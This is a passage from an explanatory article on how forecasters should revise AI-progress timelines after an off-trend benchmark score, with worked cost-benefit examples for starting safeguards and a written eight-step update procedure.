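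He had set a deadline and named the result that would change his mind. Waiting also carried little risk, because his group's forecast already included some probability of growth faster than exponential. In August, GPT-5 landed about half a doubling above the seven-month line, as o3 had. It is less clear how far this should have moved his median, because he had chosen his original dates before METR published its graph and so had based them on other evidence.

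His approach has a weakness: he moved his date later after two models but waited when other results pointed to an earlier date. This is consistent if he thought the two models were stronger evidence, or if he was ready to move his date later if the summer brought no acceleration. A forecaster who plans to change a date only if the next results point one way should already have moved it partway in that direction.

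Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project combined several inputs in its 2026 revisions, including the doubling time of METR's time horizon. Combining inputs limits how much one model's result can change the forecast. If the horizon trend has a weight of 40% and a new score makes the date from that trend five months earlier, the combined date becomes two months earlier. This protects against a faulty score only if the other inputs don't depend on the same tests.

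Expert panels have the opposite problem of updating too slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, and in 2026 it reported that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A panel's median is stable because one member can hardly move it, but for the same reason it doesn't change when only a minority has noticed a real shift. The benchmark results show that a stable forecast can still be poor, though they don't show that the panel is wrong to place general AI decades away.

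### What waiting costs

Waiting does little harm if the next result comes soon. At the median pace of about seven weeks per ECI record, three more records should take around five months. Recent gaps have been longer: 86 days from Claude Fable 5 to GPT-6 Astra, and 67 from Astra to Fable 5.2. At that pace, three more records would take seven and a half months.

The delay matters most if progress has sped up. In the example above, models reach the threshold after 6.7 months if the slope has changed, so a forecaster who keeps the old estimate for five months and then corrects it gives less than two months' warning. After the same delay, seven and a half months would remain if the result reflected a level shift, and more than a year if it were an outlier.

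Since an outlier can delay the next record by months, it is better to wait for a date than for a number of records.

### When a precaution should come first

A decision to prepare can depend on a possibility that barely changes the average forecast. Suppose a company needs six months to put a safeguard in place before AI reaches the threshold. Starting now costs $1 million more than waiting five months for more models. Reaching the threshold without the safeguard costs $10 million.

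If the slope has changed, the threshold is 6.7 months away and the safeguard is ready only if work starts at once. With a level shift or an outlier, the company can wait five months and still finish in time. Starting now therefore prevents an expected loss of

P(slope change) · $10 million

and is worthwhile if that probability is above 10%. Before the off-trend score, it was 2.5%, so the company should have waited. After the score it was 28%, and starting at once prevented an expected loss of $2.8 million for $1 million.

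Starting early can be worthwhile even if the company thinks the result is probably an outlier. If it gives the slope change and the level shift a 10% probability each and the outlier 80%, starting early breaks even, although its average forecast has moved only from 17.6 months to 16.0. If starting early cost $4 million, the combined probability of a slope change or level shift would have to exceed 40%, and it would be worth waiting for more evidence.

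Keeping the two decisions separate also protects the forecast from bias. A 10% chance of a damaging surprise is enough to justify a safeguard, so someone who wants one doesn't need to publish an earlier date than they believe, as they may otherwise be tempted to do.

### Rules written in advance

A forecaster can settle most of these questions before the next score arrives. For the ECI, a written procedure might look like this:

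1. **Measure:** Use the ECI and a straight line through the record-setters since September 2024, with all scores from the same edition of the index.
2. **Size of miss:** Treat a score on or outside Epoch's 90% prediction interval, above or below, as off trend. Add any other record-setter to the fit in the usual way, so that the forecast also moves a little on ordinary results.
3. **Starting weights:** Before the score, write down the probability of each reading and the largest gap that a break could produce.
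4. **First revision:** Within a week, calculate the new weights and move the line by the gap times the probability that it will last. Widen the interval and publish the date under each reading with its probability.
5. **Retest:** Look for a result on fresh tasks or an independent index. If the score turns out to be faulty, reverse the revision.
6. **Follow-up releases:** Take the best new model from any developer in each of the next three two-month periods. Recalculate the weights after each one.
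7. **Decision date:** After six months, adopt one reading if its probability is above 80%. Otherwise keep averaging the old and new lines.
8. **Precautions:** List separately the probability at which each preparation should begin.

The sixth step works best if the forecaster also writes down what each reading predicts. For Fable 5.2, which has a gap of 6.1 points, the predicted gaps to the old line are as follows.

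| Reading | After 2 months | After 4 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Level shift | +6.1 | +6.1 | +6.1 |
| Slope change (ratio 2) | +8.5 | +10.9 | +13.2 |

The 80% in the seventh step is a matter of judgment. A lower figure leads to earlier decisions and more reversals, so a forecaster whose readers can't easily change their plans should set it higher.

A forecaster who writes these rules after seeing Fable 5.2's score can still apply them to the follow-up releases, but not as evidence that Fable 5.2 itself was off trend, because they already knew its score when they decided how large a miss would count.
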